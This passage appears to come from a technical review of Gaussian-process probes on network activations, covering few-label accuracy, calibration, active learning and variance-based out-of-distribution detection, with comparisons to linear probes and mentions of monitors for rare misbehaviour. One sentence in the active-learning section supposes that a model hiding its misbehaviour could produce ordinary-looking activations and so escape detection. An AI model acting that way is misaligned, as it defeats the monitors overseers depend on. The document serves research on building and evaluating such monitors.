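Unlike a penalised linear probe, a GP probe averages over classifiers, but this averaging cannot improve its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 when the posterior of f is Gaussian. Suppose the posterior mean m(a) is positive. Then for every x > 0, the Gaussian density is higher at x than at −x. The logistic curve is as far above 0.5 at x as it is below 0.5 at −x, so the values above 0.5 outweigh those below, and the judged probability is greater than 0.5. If m(a) is negative, the same reasoning puts it below 0.5. GPP therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as its mean classifier, σ(m(a)), however large the variance is.

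At other thresholds, averaging can change the decision. In the earlier example, the input with a long perpendicular part had a probability of 0.95 before averaging and 0.62 after, so it would trigger an alarm set at 0.8 only without averaging. Averaging can also change the ranking of inputs, and therefore the AUROC. For an exact GP classifier, the equality is only approximate because the posterior is lopsided, but the similar error rates that Nickisch and Rasmussen found suggest the difference rarely matters.

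Any gain in accuracy at 0.5 must therefore come from the mean classifier, which depends on the prior, the kernel and the way the method uses labels. In GPP, the mean classifier can be very simple. If the labelled activations are unrelated to one another, as they nearly are after centring in high dimensions, the formula for the posterior mean with GPP's usual settings reduces to

m(a) = 4.69 × (sum of similarities to the positives − sum of similarities to the negatives).

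With equal numbers of positives and negatives and activations of equal length, this ranks inputs in the same order as a cosine similarity probe, one of the baselines that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested. That probe averages the activations in each class and scores a new input by its cosine similarity to the positive average minus its similarity to the negative one. It has no posterior and requires no training beyond computing the two averages. Logistic regression instead gives more influence to examples that are hard to classify, and this alone could explain a difference in accuracy between it and GPP.

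### The 3D Shapes experiment

Wang and colleagues tested how many labels GPP needs on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The images vary in six independent properties: the colours of the floor, wall and object (ten each), the object's size (eight values), its shape (four) and its orientation (fifteen). The researchers grouped the colours into warm and cool and the sizes into small and large.

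They trained three convolutional networks on different labels:

| Network | Properties it learned to label | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the three colours, size and shape | 64 |
| 2 | size and shape | 8 |
| 3 | the three colours | 8 |

They then probed every network for colour concepts, such as whether the wall is warm, and for geometry concepts (size and shape). The probes were GPP with its usual settings, a logistic-regression linear probe, and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. The test images did not overlap with the probes' labelled examples.

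GPP and the linear probe had comparable AUROC and needed comparable numbers of labels. About ten labels were enough for the colour concepts. The SVM was also competitive. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, so if averaging over classifiers changed the ranking, the change was either small or unhelpful.

The choice of network made a clearer difference than the choice of probe. The probes read geometry poorly from Network 3, which had never needed to distinguish shapes, but they read colour well from Network 2, even though it had no colour labels. Wang and colleagues explain that colour is the only cue that separates an object from its background, so a network has to detect colour to find the shape.

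GPP worked with very few labels, as the paper claims, but so did the linear probe on these images. The concepts were also easy. The images are clean, and two of the three networks had learned to classify colours, so colour probably lies along strong directions in their activations. The paper doesn't give the linear probe's penalty strength, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the linear probe would have beaten GPP with a tuned penalty. The advantages the paper reports for GPP concern fuzzy labels and its estimates of its own uncertainty.

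### Few labels on language models

Language models offer harder concepts, and several teams have trained probes on them with few labels, though without GPs. The broadest study is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The concepts in their 113 datasets ranged from whether a headline ran on the front page to whether one sentence implies another. They compared five kinds of probe:

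- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- PCA regression, which keeps only the directions of greatest variation and fits an unpenalised logistic regression to them
- nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- small neural networks.

PCA regression and nearest neighbours each isolate part of the argument for GP probes. PCA regression assumes that concepts lie in high-variance directions, and nearest neighbours assumes only that similar inputs have similar labels. With up to 1,024 training examples, penalised logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC.

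For smaller training sets, Kantamneni and colleagues compared toolkits instead of individual methods, to test whether adding a sparse autoencoder to the toolkit would help. In each case they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and measured it on test data. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a longer vector with few non-zero entries, ideally one for each concept. Like a GP prior, it adds information from outside the labels, and the team expected it to help most when labels were scarce. On average, adding it did not improve results at any of the 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024.

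The experiment also shows that it is hard to choose a method with few labels. With 4 to 12 examples, the researchers held out two at a time for validation. With two or three, they had to validate on the training examples. At the smallest sizes, most methods achieved a perfect validation AUROC, so the researchers could not use the scores to tell good methods from bad ones. Someone choosing between GP kernels this way would face the same ties. Using GPP's fixed default settings avoids the choice, but those settings may not suit the concept.

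Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments with 1 to 10 positives suggest that the choice of training data can matter as much as the method. For their five best probes, training on all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on dishonesty. The benefit did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share caught fell by 0.031.

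Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number. The cosine similarity probe's performance dropped sharply, possibly because many near-identical emails shifted its average for the positive class. GPP might have the same weakness, because its mean classifier can closely resemble that probe. In the same experiments, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

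GPP's published form leaves open how to balance the classes when training on a few positives and many negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss of their linear probes so that the two classes counted equally. GPP gives every label the same strength s, so 1,750 negatives could overwhelm three positives. A larger s for the positives could correct this, but it would also make the probe more certain about each of them.

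Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, obtained a larger gain by changing the activations. Using GPT-4o, they tested for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. After each text, they added a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. This "prompted probing" was broadly the most data-efficient method they tried, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was widest when labels were fewest.

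Their explanation is that the question causes the model to gather information about the concept at the last token. In terms of the effective-dimension argument, the prompt may move the concept into a stronger direction. Another of their tests supports this reading. They took the differences between the prompted activations for all pairs of training examples and found the single direction in which these differences varied most. They used the labels only to decide which end of that direction was positive. With few labels, this classifier did about as well as prompted probing in some tests.

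The prompt requires extra computation because the model must process the text again along with the question. But when the question comes last, the model can process the text once and reuse that pass for many concepts. The model's own answer provides a baseline that needs no labels. Comparing the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked well on most of the tasks, and probes beat it only when they had enough training data. The exception was wrong factual answers, where probes did much better. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not help.

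The strength of the penalty mattered too. Tillman and Mossing found that probes on raw activations worked best with C = 0.001, where C is the inverse penalty strength in scikit-learn. This corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a variance of 0.001 on each weight. For activations with a norm of about 69, this prior gives the score the same variance as GPP's default, 4.80. Tyagi and Heimersheim used C = 1 for their main results, a much weaker penalty for activations of that norm. A GP probe could beat a linear probe with C = 1 just by having a more suitable prior.

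### Gaussian processes on language-model activations

No published experiment appears to have compared a GP classifier with a penalised linear probe when both are trained on few labels to read a concept from a language model's activations. Related work differs from this comparison in at least one important way.

*SIKA-GP* (2026) adds a GP layer to a transformer's 768-dimensional final hidden states to sort users' requests into 150 intents and flag requests that fit none of them. The layer learns from the dataset's standard training split, so the experiment provides little evidence about scarce labels. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses GPs to add uncertainty estimates to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, with about 12 million vectors recorded from Wikipedia text. The estimates are for the model's next-token predictions, and the experiment has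 no labelled concept.

Other projects predict whether a model's answer is correct, which counts as a concept here. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses Bayesian linear regressions to predict each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. It then learns the concept itself with an ordinary, non-Bayesian linear classifier, a penalised logistic regression that turns the results into a score for the answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses a GP classifier for models that answer questions about images, but the classifier's inputs are measures of how consistent the model's answers are in meaning, rather than activations.

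The most encouraging result with few labels is in *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes*, which uses a GP classifier on features from a deep network to detect synthetic voices. The classifier adapted to unfamiliar voice generators better than four other methods and did well even with a single example. The reported baselines do not include a penalised linear classifier on the same features, so the advantage could come from the features, the prior or the GP.

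The missing comparison would be easy to run by adding a GP probe to the toolkit of Kantamneni and colleagues and checking whether test AUROC rises on their 113 datasets with ten labels per dataset. Including logistic regression with the same kernel and prior would show whether any improvement requires a GP.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A GP probe might also reduce the number of labels needed by helping its builder choose which inputs to label, an approach called active learning. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A selection rule picks the most informative examples from an unlabelled pool, people label them, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives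 general reasons to expect active learning to require fewer labels.

A common rule for linear probes is to label the input with a probability closest to 0.5 next. This can waste labels on ambiguous inputs. In GPP, an activation with two opposite labels and one unrelated to any labelled input both have a judged probability of 0.50, but their latent variances are 0.31 and 4.80. The linear rule ranks these inputs equally, while a rule based on variance picks the unfamiliar one, where a label is more likely to add information.

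In thousands of dimensions, picking the input with the highest variance can waste a label. After one positive label, the variance at an unrelated input with 4,096 independent entries is typically within 0.001 of its prior value. Almost all the inputs in the pool are therefore nearly tied for the highest variance, and the rule picks the one least like the labelled input. That input may be so unusual that its label gives no information about the rest.

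A better rule picks the input whose label would most reduce the variance across the whole pool. In GP regression, a reading at a reduces the variance at another input a* by

c(a*, a)² / (c(a, a) + τ²),

where c is the posterior covariance before the new reading. Adding this up over the pool favours inputs that resemble many others, so it directs labels towards the strong directions first. If the concept lies in a weak direction, the rule can choose badly, for the same reason that the prior does.

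The formula contains no labels, so with fixed noise a builder could choose all 20 inputs before anyone labels them, then train an ordinary linear probe on the labeled set. In GPP the noise depends on the label, so the builder would have to average over both possible labels at each step, but the benefit would still come mainly from the kernel. An active-learning test would therefore need to compare GPP with a linear probe trained on the same inputs.

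The gain from choosing which examples to label should depend on the concept. Checkervarty trained probes on synthetic examples of one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The typical AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations but 0.80 for instruction-following. With real conversations, the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. Almost any selection of labels would therefore work for high-stakes situations. For instruction-following, a rule that detects a kind of conversation the labels don't cover could save many labels, but it would work only if that kind also differed in the activations.

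Active learning is also harder when positives are rare. If one input in 1,000 is positive, 100 random labels have less than a 10% chance of including even one. Selecting by variance improves those odds only if the positives have unusual activations, and a model that hides its misbehaviour might produce activations that look ordinary. Ranking the pool by predicted probability is more likely to find positives once the probe has an example or two, though mostly ones that resemble those examples.

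Wang and colleagues list active few-shot learning as future work, and no published test of it for activation probes appears to exist.

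## Whether the stated confidence is calibrated

Averaging over classifiers leaves GPP's yes-or-no answers unchanged, so it can only improve the probabilities. Bayesian theory guarantees these are calibrated on average over many concepts if the probe's assumptions about the concepts are true. GPP's usual settings break those assumptions and make it overconfident after a single label. Wang and colleagues showed that GPP handles fuzzy labels much better than an ensemble of linear probes, but they did not measure its calibration.

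### What Bayesian theory promises

The guarantee has three conditions:

- the concept comes from the prior, as if someone had drawn a classifier at random from the GP
- each label is positive with the probability that this classifier gives, independently of the other labels
- the probe computes the posterior exactly.

Let D be the labelled examples and y the label of a new input. Under these conditions the judged probability p equals P(y = 1 | D), and for every value s,

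P(y = 1 | p = s) = s.

The proof averages over the many sets of labelled examples that lead to an output of s. Given any one of these sets, the chance of a positive label is s, so the average is also s.

This matches the earlier definition of calibration, except that the probability now ranges over concepts as well as inputs. Suppose that the chance g of a positive label at some activation is uniform between 0 and 1 across concepts. After one positive label there, the judged probability of a second is E[g²]/E[g] = 2/3. Across thousands of such concepts whose first label was positive, the second would be positive about two-thirds of the time. But a developer who builds a probe for only one concept has no guarantee that 2/3 is right for that concept, since the true figure would be 90% if g = 0.9 and 30% if g = 0.3.

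If a probe's prior is wrong, even its average confidence doesn't match its accuracy. If g follows Beta(0.1, 0.1) across concepts, the second label matches the first 92% of the time. A probe that assumes g is uniform predicts a match with 67% confidence, so it is underconfident. If g is uniform and the probe assumes Beta(0.1, 0.1), it predicts a match with 92% confidence but is right 67% of the time.

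### Whether real concepts meet the conditions

Wang and colleagues assume the first two conditions, that some random process generated the concept and that the labels follow from it independently. They then use a particular process, the GP with the cosine kernel. Under this prior, all directions of the normalised activation matter equally and every concept is expected to be true of half of all inputs. Real concepts don't arise this way, since developers choose them because they matter, and often because they expect the network to represent them.

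One could test the prior by fitting probes to many concepts that have plenty of labels and checking whether the fitted weights look like draws from the prior. The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues would allow this for Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that users plot the prior and posterior densities for different settings and pick the settings that match their beliefs.

GPP can be calibrated even when its prior is wrong. In the earlier exclusive-or example, it gives every input a 0.50 probability of being positive. If half the inputs are positive, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they do not distinguish positives from negatives.

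The second condition fails when labels share errors. GPT-4o labelled the training messages of McKenzie and colleagues, and if it misjudges one kind of message, all the labels of that kind will be wrong. A probe that treats those labels as independent will become more certain of the mistake with each one. The same team discarded messages with middling stakes. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it leaves the probe no borderline cases to learn from, so the concept looks more clear-cut in training than it will be in use.

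GPP breaks the second and third conditions, because it counts every label five times and replaces labels with artificial readings. At an activation with one positive label, it gives a probability of 0.98, which implies a 2% risk of error. The probability should be 0.92 (an 8% risk) if g follows Beta(0.1, 0.1), or 0.71 (a 29% risk) if g follows the Gaussian approximation that GPP uses.

### How the settings determine the confidence

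For a single positive label, the table shows how the judged probability changes as the user varies ε or s. The third column is the mean of the Beta distribution that GPP is meant to approximate, (ε + s)/(2ε + s), and the last two columns are GPP's outputs.

| Prior | Strength s | Mean of the updated Beta | GPP at the labelled activation | GPP at a similarity of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
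| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

All four rows use the same evidence, but the stated chance of error at the labelled activation ranges from 2% to 38%. Only the rows with s = 1 count the label once, as Bayes' rule requires.

More labels reduce the effect of s on the probability but not on the uncertainty about it. With five positive and five negative labels on the same activation, the Beta mean is 0.50 for any s, but with ε = 0.1 its standard deviation falls from 0.15 at s = 1 to 0.07 at s = 5. A user who relied on the smaller value to decide whether to collect more labels would stop too early.

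The last column of the table explains the 91% in the "blicket" example. Under the usual settings, a single positive label at a similarity of 0.73 gives 91% and an alea of 0.21, close to the published 0.22. With a uniform prior and s = 1, the same two photographs would have given 58%. The 91% therefore depends at least as much on the settings as on what the network represents about olives.

Wang and colleagues call it irrational for a probe to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 when its episteme is low. The published blicket scores, 91% with an episteme of 0.49, appear to break this rule, but they are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. If episteme is the negative entropy of g, no distribution can break the rule, because an episteme near zero means that g is nearly uniform and so has a mean near 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that GPP never made extreme predictions at low episteme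 in their experiments, but this follows from the definition and is not evidence of calibration.

The rule is also doubtful as a general principle. Someone who knows that a concept applies to one input in 1,000 should give an extreme probability, 0.001, before seeing any labels.

### The fuzzy-label experiment

The best evidence that GPP's probabilities are calibrated comes from a test with artificially fuzzy concepts. Wang and colleagues reused the 3D Shapes images and the network trained to label colour, size and shape together, and probed it for colour concepts, such as whether the wall is warm. In the probes' training labels, they kept each positive label with a fixed probability (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and otherwise changed it to negative. They left negative labels unchanged. A good probe should therefore give a warm wall a probability of 0.25 when a quarter of positive labels are kept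 on average, and 1 when all are kept.

The paper compares GPP with an ensemble of 100 linear probes. Each probe is trained on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the labelled examples and equal in size to the original set. The ensemble's probability is the average of its members' probabilities.

GPP's probabilities had a much higher Pearson correlation with the true label probabilities than the ensemble's did at every number of labels. The difference was clearest when half the positive labels had been flipped. With 8 or more labels, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities to individual images. GPP's outputs clustered around 0.5 as its episteme rose, and its alea approached the correct value of 0.69. When no labels were flipped, GPP's alea fell towards zero.

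With half the positive labels flipped, the ensemble gave about half of the warm-walled images a probability between 0.8 and 1, and most of the others a probability between 0 and 0.2. Its mean was therefore close to the correct value of 0.5, but its probabilities for individual images were wrong. If we take 0.9 and 0.1 as typical values, its expected calibration error on these images is 0.4. A probe that gave every image 0.5 would have an error of zero.

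GPP also ranked the images well despite the noisy labels. When only a quarter of the positive labels remained, its AUROC against the original labels was still almost 1. Its accuracy was about 0.5, because it gave most warm-walled images a probability below 0.5 and so classified them as negative. That is correct for predicting the noisy labels but not for recovering the colour of the wall.

Pearson correlation does not measure calibration, because stretching, shrinking or shifting all the probabilities leaves it unchanged. A probe that gave 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 where the true values were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have a perfect correlation of 1, although its outputs would be off by as much as 0.40. Wang and colleagues report no expected calibration error, Brier score or reliability diagram for this experiment or any other. Their scatter plots do suggest that GPP was roughly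 right at 0.5 when it had enough labels, which correlation alone would not show. Since they set the true probability for every image, they could also have reported the average squared difference between it and the probe's output.

The choice of baseline matters more. With few labels in many dimensions, a weakly penalised linear probe can fit every flipped label by exploiting small differences between images. A stronger penalty discourages this, because small differences require large weights. Suppose eight training images all have a true label probability of 0.5, and four of the labels happen to be positive. All the images have a similarity of 0.90 to one another, and a new image is by chance 0.02 more similar, on average, to the four labelled positive. The right answer is still 0.5. The three methods give:

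| Probe | Probability for the new image |
|---|---|
| linear, no penalty, 100 training steps | 0.98 |
| GPP with its usual settings | 0.65 |
| linear, L2 penalty equivalent to GPP's prior | 0.54 |

The first row uses the growth formula of Soudry and colleagues without its remainder. In this example the penalised probe handles the flipped labels better than GPP, which follows each label more closely because its artificial readings are strong. Such a strong penalty could make the probe too cautious when the labels are clean, so the example doesn't show which is better overall, but it does show that GPP's advantage over the ensemble could come from regularisation alone. The published experiment includes neither a linear probe with a tuned penalty nor a Laplace-approximated Bayesian logistic regression. Comparing GPP with either would have separated the benefit of a prior from the benefit of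 GPP itself.

### When positives are rare

GPP gives f a prior mean of zero, so it starts from a probability of 0.50 for every input. That starting point is reasonable for a concept like "the wall is warm", but not for a monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour. Suppose one input in 1,000 is positive, and the probe is run on 10,000 inputs unrelated to its labelled examples. With centred activations, GPP gives all of them 0.50, which implies 5,000 positives when there are about 10. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a calibrated probe is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. At that threshold, GPP would raise an alarm on all 10,000 inputs.

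Inputs that resemble the labelled ones are affected too. Take a probe that is calibrated when half of the inputs are positive, and use it where the share of positives is π. If positives and negatives each look the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of every output by π/(1 − π):

| Share of positives in use | Correct probability where the probe gives 0.98 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.84 |
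| 1% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 |

Any probe trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives has this problem, whether or not it is a GP. So does a linear probe whose loss gives the two classes equal weight. Neither AUROC nor a test set with balanced classes reveals it.

If the developer knows the rate π, they can correct for it by subtracting ln((1 − π)/π) from the log odds of every output, which is 6.9 at a rate of one in 1,000. In a GP probe, they can also build the rate into the prior by lowering the mean of f. With GPP's prior variance of 4.80, the mean has to be about −9.2 at that rate instead of −6.9, because averaging over such a wide distribution moves small probabilities towards 0.5. For rare misbehaviour, though, the rate may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the corrected probabilities are then uncertain by about as much.

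### Measured calibration of ordinary probes

Several teams have measured the calibration of non-Bayesian probes on language models. Most of these probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Their results are the baseline a GP probe would have to beat.

With thousands of labels, a linear probe can be well calibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. It trained linear probes on the judge's last-token activation to predict whether its verdict was right, minimising the Brier score instead of the cross-entropy. The two training datasets hold about 23,000 examples in total. On held-out data from these datasets, the probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.018 and 0.093 for six judges, compared with between 0.074 and 0.213 when the judges stated their confidence in words.

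The team also compared the Brier score with cross-entropy and focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples, and found that the Brier score gave the best calibration. This is probably because the Brier score improves very little when a probe goes from confident to extremely confident. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.98 to 0.9997 lowers the score by only 0.0004. But a probe with more weights than labels can still fit every label exactly under this loss, so these results do not show that it would help with 20 labels.

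The probes did worse on RewardBench, a set of easier comparisons they had not been trained on. Their ECE was 0.067 to 0.190, compared with 0.007 to 0.078 for the judges' stated confidence. The judges were right more often on this set, and the probes' probabilities were too low. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and suggest that this may be desirable where false positives are especially harmful. The low probabilities also look like a base-rate error, because a probe trained on harder comparisons would predict more mistakes than an easy set contains.

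Calibration is much worse with few labels. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of five open models to predict whether the models would answer factual, logical and mathematical questions correctly. With 25 training examples, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 to 0.34 for probes using activations from before the model answered, and 0.21 to 0.29 for probes using activations from afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the training set to 500 examples reduced the pre-answer probe's ECE from 0.34 to 0.23.

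These are the closest published figures to the setting GPP is meant for, but the probes had very weak regularisation. Kale rescaled every activation entry to a variance of 1 and kept scikit-learn's default penalty, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1 for each weight. For an activation with 4,096 entries, this gives the score a prior variance of about 4,096 at a typical training example, compared with 4.80 in GPP. With only 25 examples, a linear probe can also fit any labels. A stronger penalty might remove much of the error without averaging over classifiers.

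Kale obtained better calibration by training on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. A first probe read the activations after the answer, and a second learned to predict the first one's output from the activations before the answer. With 25 examples, the second probe had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.30, and for all five models this was lower than the ECE of an ordinary pre-answer probe. A target of 0.7 pushes a probe's predictions toward the extremes less than a target of 1 does. However, the first probe was trained on the full training set, so the second indirectly used many more than 25 labels.

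Non-linear probes gave conflicting results. In Kale's comparison with 600 training examples, logistic regression on post-answer activations had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.22, depending on the type of question, while a neural network with one hidden layer had 0.33 to 0.48. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, trained both kinds of probe on Qwen3.5-9B and found them about equally good:

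| Probe | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| neural network | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

Before and after scaling, the neural network had a lower ECE than the linear probe but a higher Brier score. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely, but the linear probe separated right answers from wrong ones better.

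Platt scaling can give a low ECE to almost any signal if there are enough labels to fit it. In the same experiments, it reduced the ECE from 0.629 to 0.025 for a score based on the entropy of the model's sampled answers. Shi and colleagues warn that such figures can mislead when they are computed on several pooled datasets. Recalibrating the confidence scores of three commercial models lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.60, and is right 45% of the time on one dataset and 75% on another of equal size. The pooled ECE is zero, but a user who works with only one dataset sees an error of 0.15.

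The Bayesian guarantee has the same limitation, since it promises calibration only for a pool of concepts.

### Whether the Bayesian part helps

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* tests what Bayesian modelling adds. The method fits two sets of Bayesian regressions between layers, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. A final logistic regression then scores a new answer by how well each set fits the activations. The baseline is the probability the LLM assigned to its chosen answer.

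The method had a higher AUROC than the baseline on all four models, and the difference was significant on three. Its ECE before recalibration was between 0.025 and 0.047, against 0.093 to 0.258 for the baseline. But two non-Bayesian variants did just as well, with ECEs between 0.024 and 0.055. One used ordinary regression between layers, and the other ignored the previous layer and fitted a simple Gaussian to each neuron. Logistic regression on the raw activations had an ECE of 0.029 to 0.038. The good calibration therefore seems to come from the final logistic regression, which was trained on thousands of labels, and not from the posterior distributions.

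This is expected with so much data, because the posterior is narrow and averaging over it changes little. The experiment does not rule out a benefit with 20 labels.

It also shows that a method can have a low ECE and still separate the classes poorly. After recalibration with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the probabilities, the baseline had the lowest ECE on three of the four models. On Qwen3-8B its ECE was 0.013, but its AUROC was only 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the Bayesian method.

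### Scoring against a known probability

A yes-or-no label is a poor estimate of the true probability for a single input. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model each question 100 times and recorded how often it was right. They use "capability calibration" to mean that confidence matches this success rate. Linear probes predicted the rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. The team tested three models on seven datasets.

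Let μ be the success rate for a question. Yang and colleagues proved that the expected Brier score against single answers is the Brier score against μ plus the average of μ(1 − μ). The second term comes from randomness in the answers, so no probe that sees only the question can remove it. The same formula applies to the fuzzy-label experiment. When half the positive labels have flipped, the true probability for each warm-walled image is 0.5. A probe that predicts 0.5 for every such image scores 0 against the true probabilities and 0.25 against the noisy labels. An ensemble that gives 0.9 to half of these images and 0.1 to the rest scores 0.16 against the true probabilities and 0.41 against the noisy labels.

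For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's Brier score against μ was 0.110. The published score for random guessing implies a randomness term of 0.059. The probe would therefore score about 0.169 against single answers, with about a third of that due to randomness in the answers. The probes had the best Brier score on all seven datasets for this model, but for gpt-oss-20b, the model's own stated confidence was usually better.

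Estimating μ from k answers adds an error with variance μ(1 − μ)/k. With 100 answers the variance is at most 0.0025, which is small compared with most of the probes' scores, but with ten it can reach 0.025, which is as large as some of the scores. A similar test of GP probes could use concepts for which many people have labelled each input, such as whether a remark is offensive. The share of people who say yes would take the place of μ.

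### Measuring calibration with few test labels

Someone with 20 labels for training will rarely have hundreds more for testing, and a small test set makes even a perfect probe look poorly calibrated. In a bin with n test labels and a true frequency q, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). ECE adds up the absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins cannot cancel. The table gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated probe whose outputs are spread evenly over ten bins:

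| Test labels | Average ECE of a perfect probe |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Kale tested on 500 examples, so calibration errors of 0.21 to 0.34 are far above what chance alone would produce. Radharapu and colleagues also tested their probes on JudgeBench, which has 620 examples. Their best ECE there, 0.048, is close to what a perfectly calibrated probe might get by chance on a dataset of that size.

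Using fewer bins to measure calibration reduces the noise but hides more of the errors. Radharapu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which has no bins. To compute it, they sort the test inputs by predicted probability and keep a running total of each label minus its prediction. The statistic is the highest value of the total minus the lowest, divided by the number of inputs. A long run of overconfident predictions pushes the total down, while chance errors partly cancel. Their version gives more weight to errors on high-confidence predictions.

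No statistic can make up for missing labels, however. Suppose a developer wants to know whether GPP's confidence of 0.98 after one label is right, or whether it should be 0.92, the value obtained by counting the label once. Ten positives in a row on similar inputs would hardly help, because the chance of that is 82% if 0.98 is right and 42% if 0.92 is. Fifty in a row would be strong evidence for 0.98, since the chances are then 38% and 1%, but a developer with 50 extra labels would do better to train on them.

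In practice, a developer can check calibration on many concepts that already have plenty of labels. They could extend the comparison proposed earlier, with ten labels for each of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, by scoring the predicted probabilities against the remaining labels. A reliability diagram that pooled the concepts would test the Bayesian guarantee directly, and Brier scores for each dataset would show how far individual concepts depart from it. The developer could also use these datasets to choose ε and s, as long as they chose the values on some concepts and tested them on others.

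## What the posterior variance detects and what it misses

A probe that is well calibrated on one kind of input can still be confidently wrong on another. GPP's warning signal for this is the posterior variance V(a) of the latent function, which is high for activations unlike the labelled ones. In the published tests, it separated ordinary images from random noise about as well as the best established detectors. But V(a) measures only how far an input is from the labelled examples. If the probe has learned the wrong concept from them, V(a) can be low on inputs the probe misclassifies.

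### Variance as a distance

After one positive label, V(a) is 1.37 at the labelled activation and 4.80 at an unrelated one. With more labels, V(a) still depends on how much of the normalised activation u(a) is perpendicular to all the labelled ones, because that part keeps its full prior variance. If the perpendicular part makes up 80% of the squared length of u(a), then V(a) is at least 0.8 × 4.80 = 3.84, whatever the labels were.

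With the cosine kernel, the variance of f_α can be written as

u(a)ᵀ [ I/v + Σ u(aᵢ)u(aᵢ)ᵀ/τᵢ² ]⁻¹ u(a),

where I is the identity matrix, τᵢ² is the noise variance of the i-th artificial reading and the sum runs over the labelled examples. The variance of f_β has the same form with its own noise variances, and V(a) is the sum of the two.

This closely resembles the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a point is relative to a set of examples:

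D²(a) = (a − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (a − μ̂).

Here μ̂ is the average of the examples and Σ̂ is their covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the examples vary little. Wang and colleagues note that GPP's variance resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but compares function values instead of activations. This makes little difference with the cosine kernel, because the function is linear in u(a).

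The term I/v matters more. With ten examples and 4,096 entries, Σ̂ has no inverse, so a detector has to restrict the distance to the few directions in which the examples differ. It then ignores how a new activation differs from the examples in any other direction, even if that difference is what makes the input unusual. In GPP, I/v makes the matrix invertible and gives the unexplored directions their full prior variance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing inverse may be why the Mahalanobis detector did worse than GPP in their tests.

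### The noise-image test

Wang and colleagues tested whether the variance could identify images unlike those the probe had seen. In their first test, the probes learned colour concepts from 3D Shapes images, using the network trained on both colour and geometry. The detectors then had to separate 1,024 ordinary 3D Shapes images from 1,024 images in which every pixel was drawn from a uniform distribution.

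The second test used photographs from ImageNet and two pre-trained networks, CoCa and the image classifier ResNet-50. The researchers formed ten pairs from six groups of animals, such as dogs and snakes or birds and lizards, and trained a probe to tell apart the two groups in each pair. For each probe, they mixed 128 new photographs of the same two groups with 128 noise images.

They compared GPP's variance with four other scores:

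- the highest class probability from a linear probe, on the assumption that the probe is less confident on strange inputs
- the Mahalanobis distance
- the distance to the nearest labelled activations
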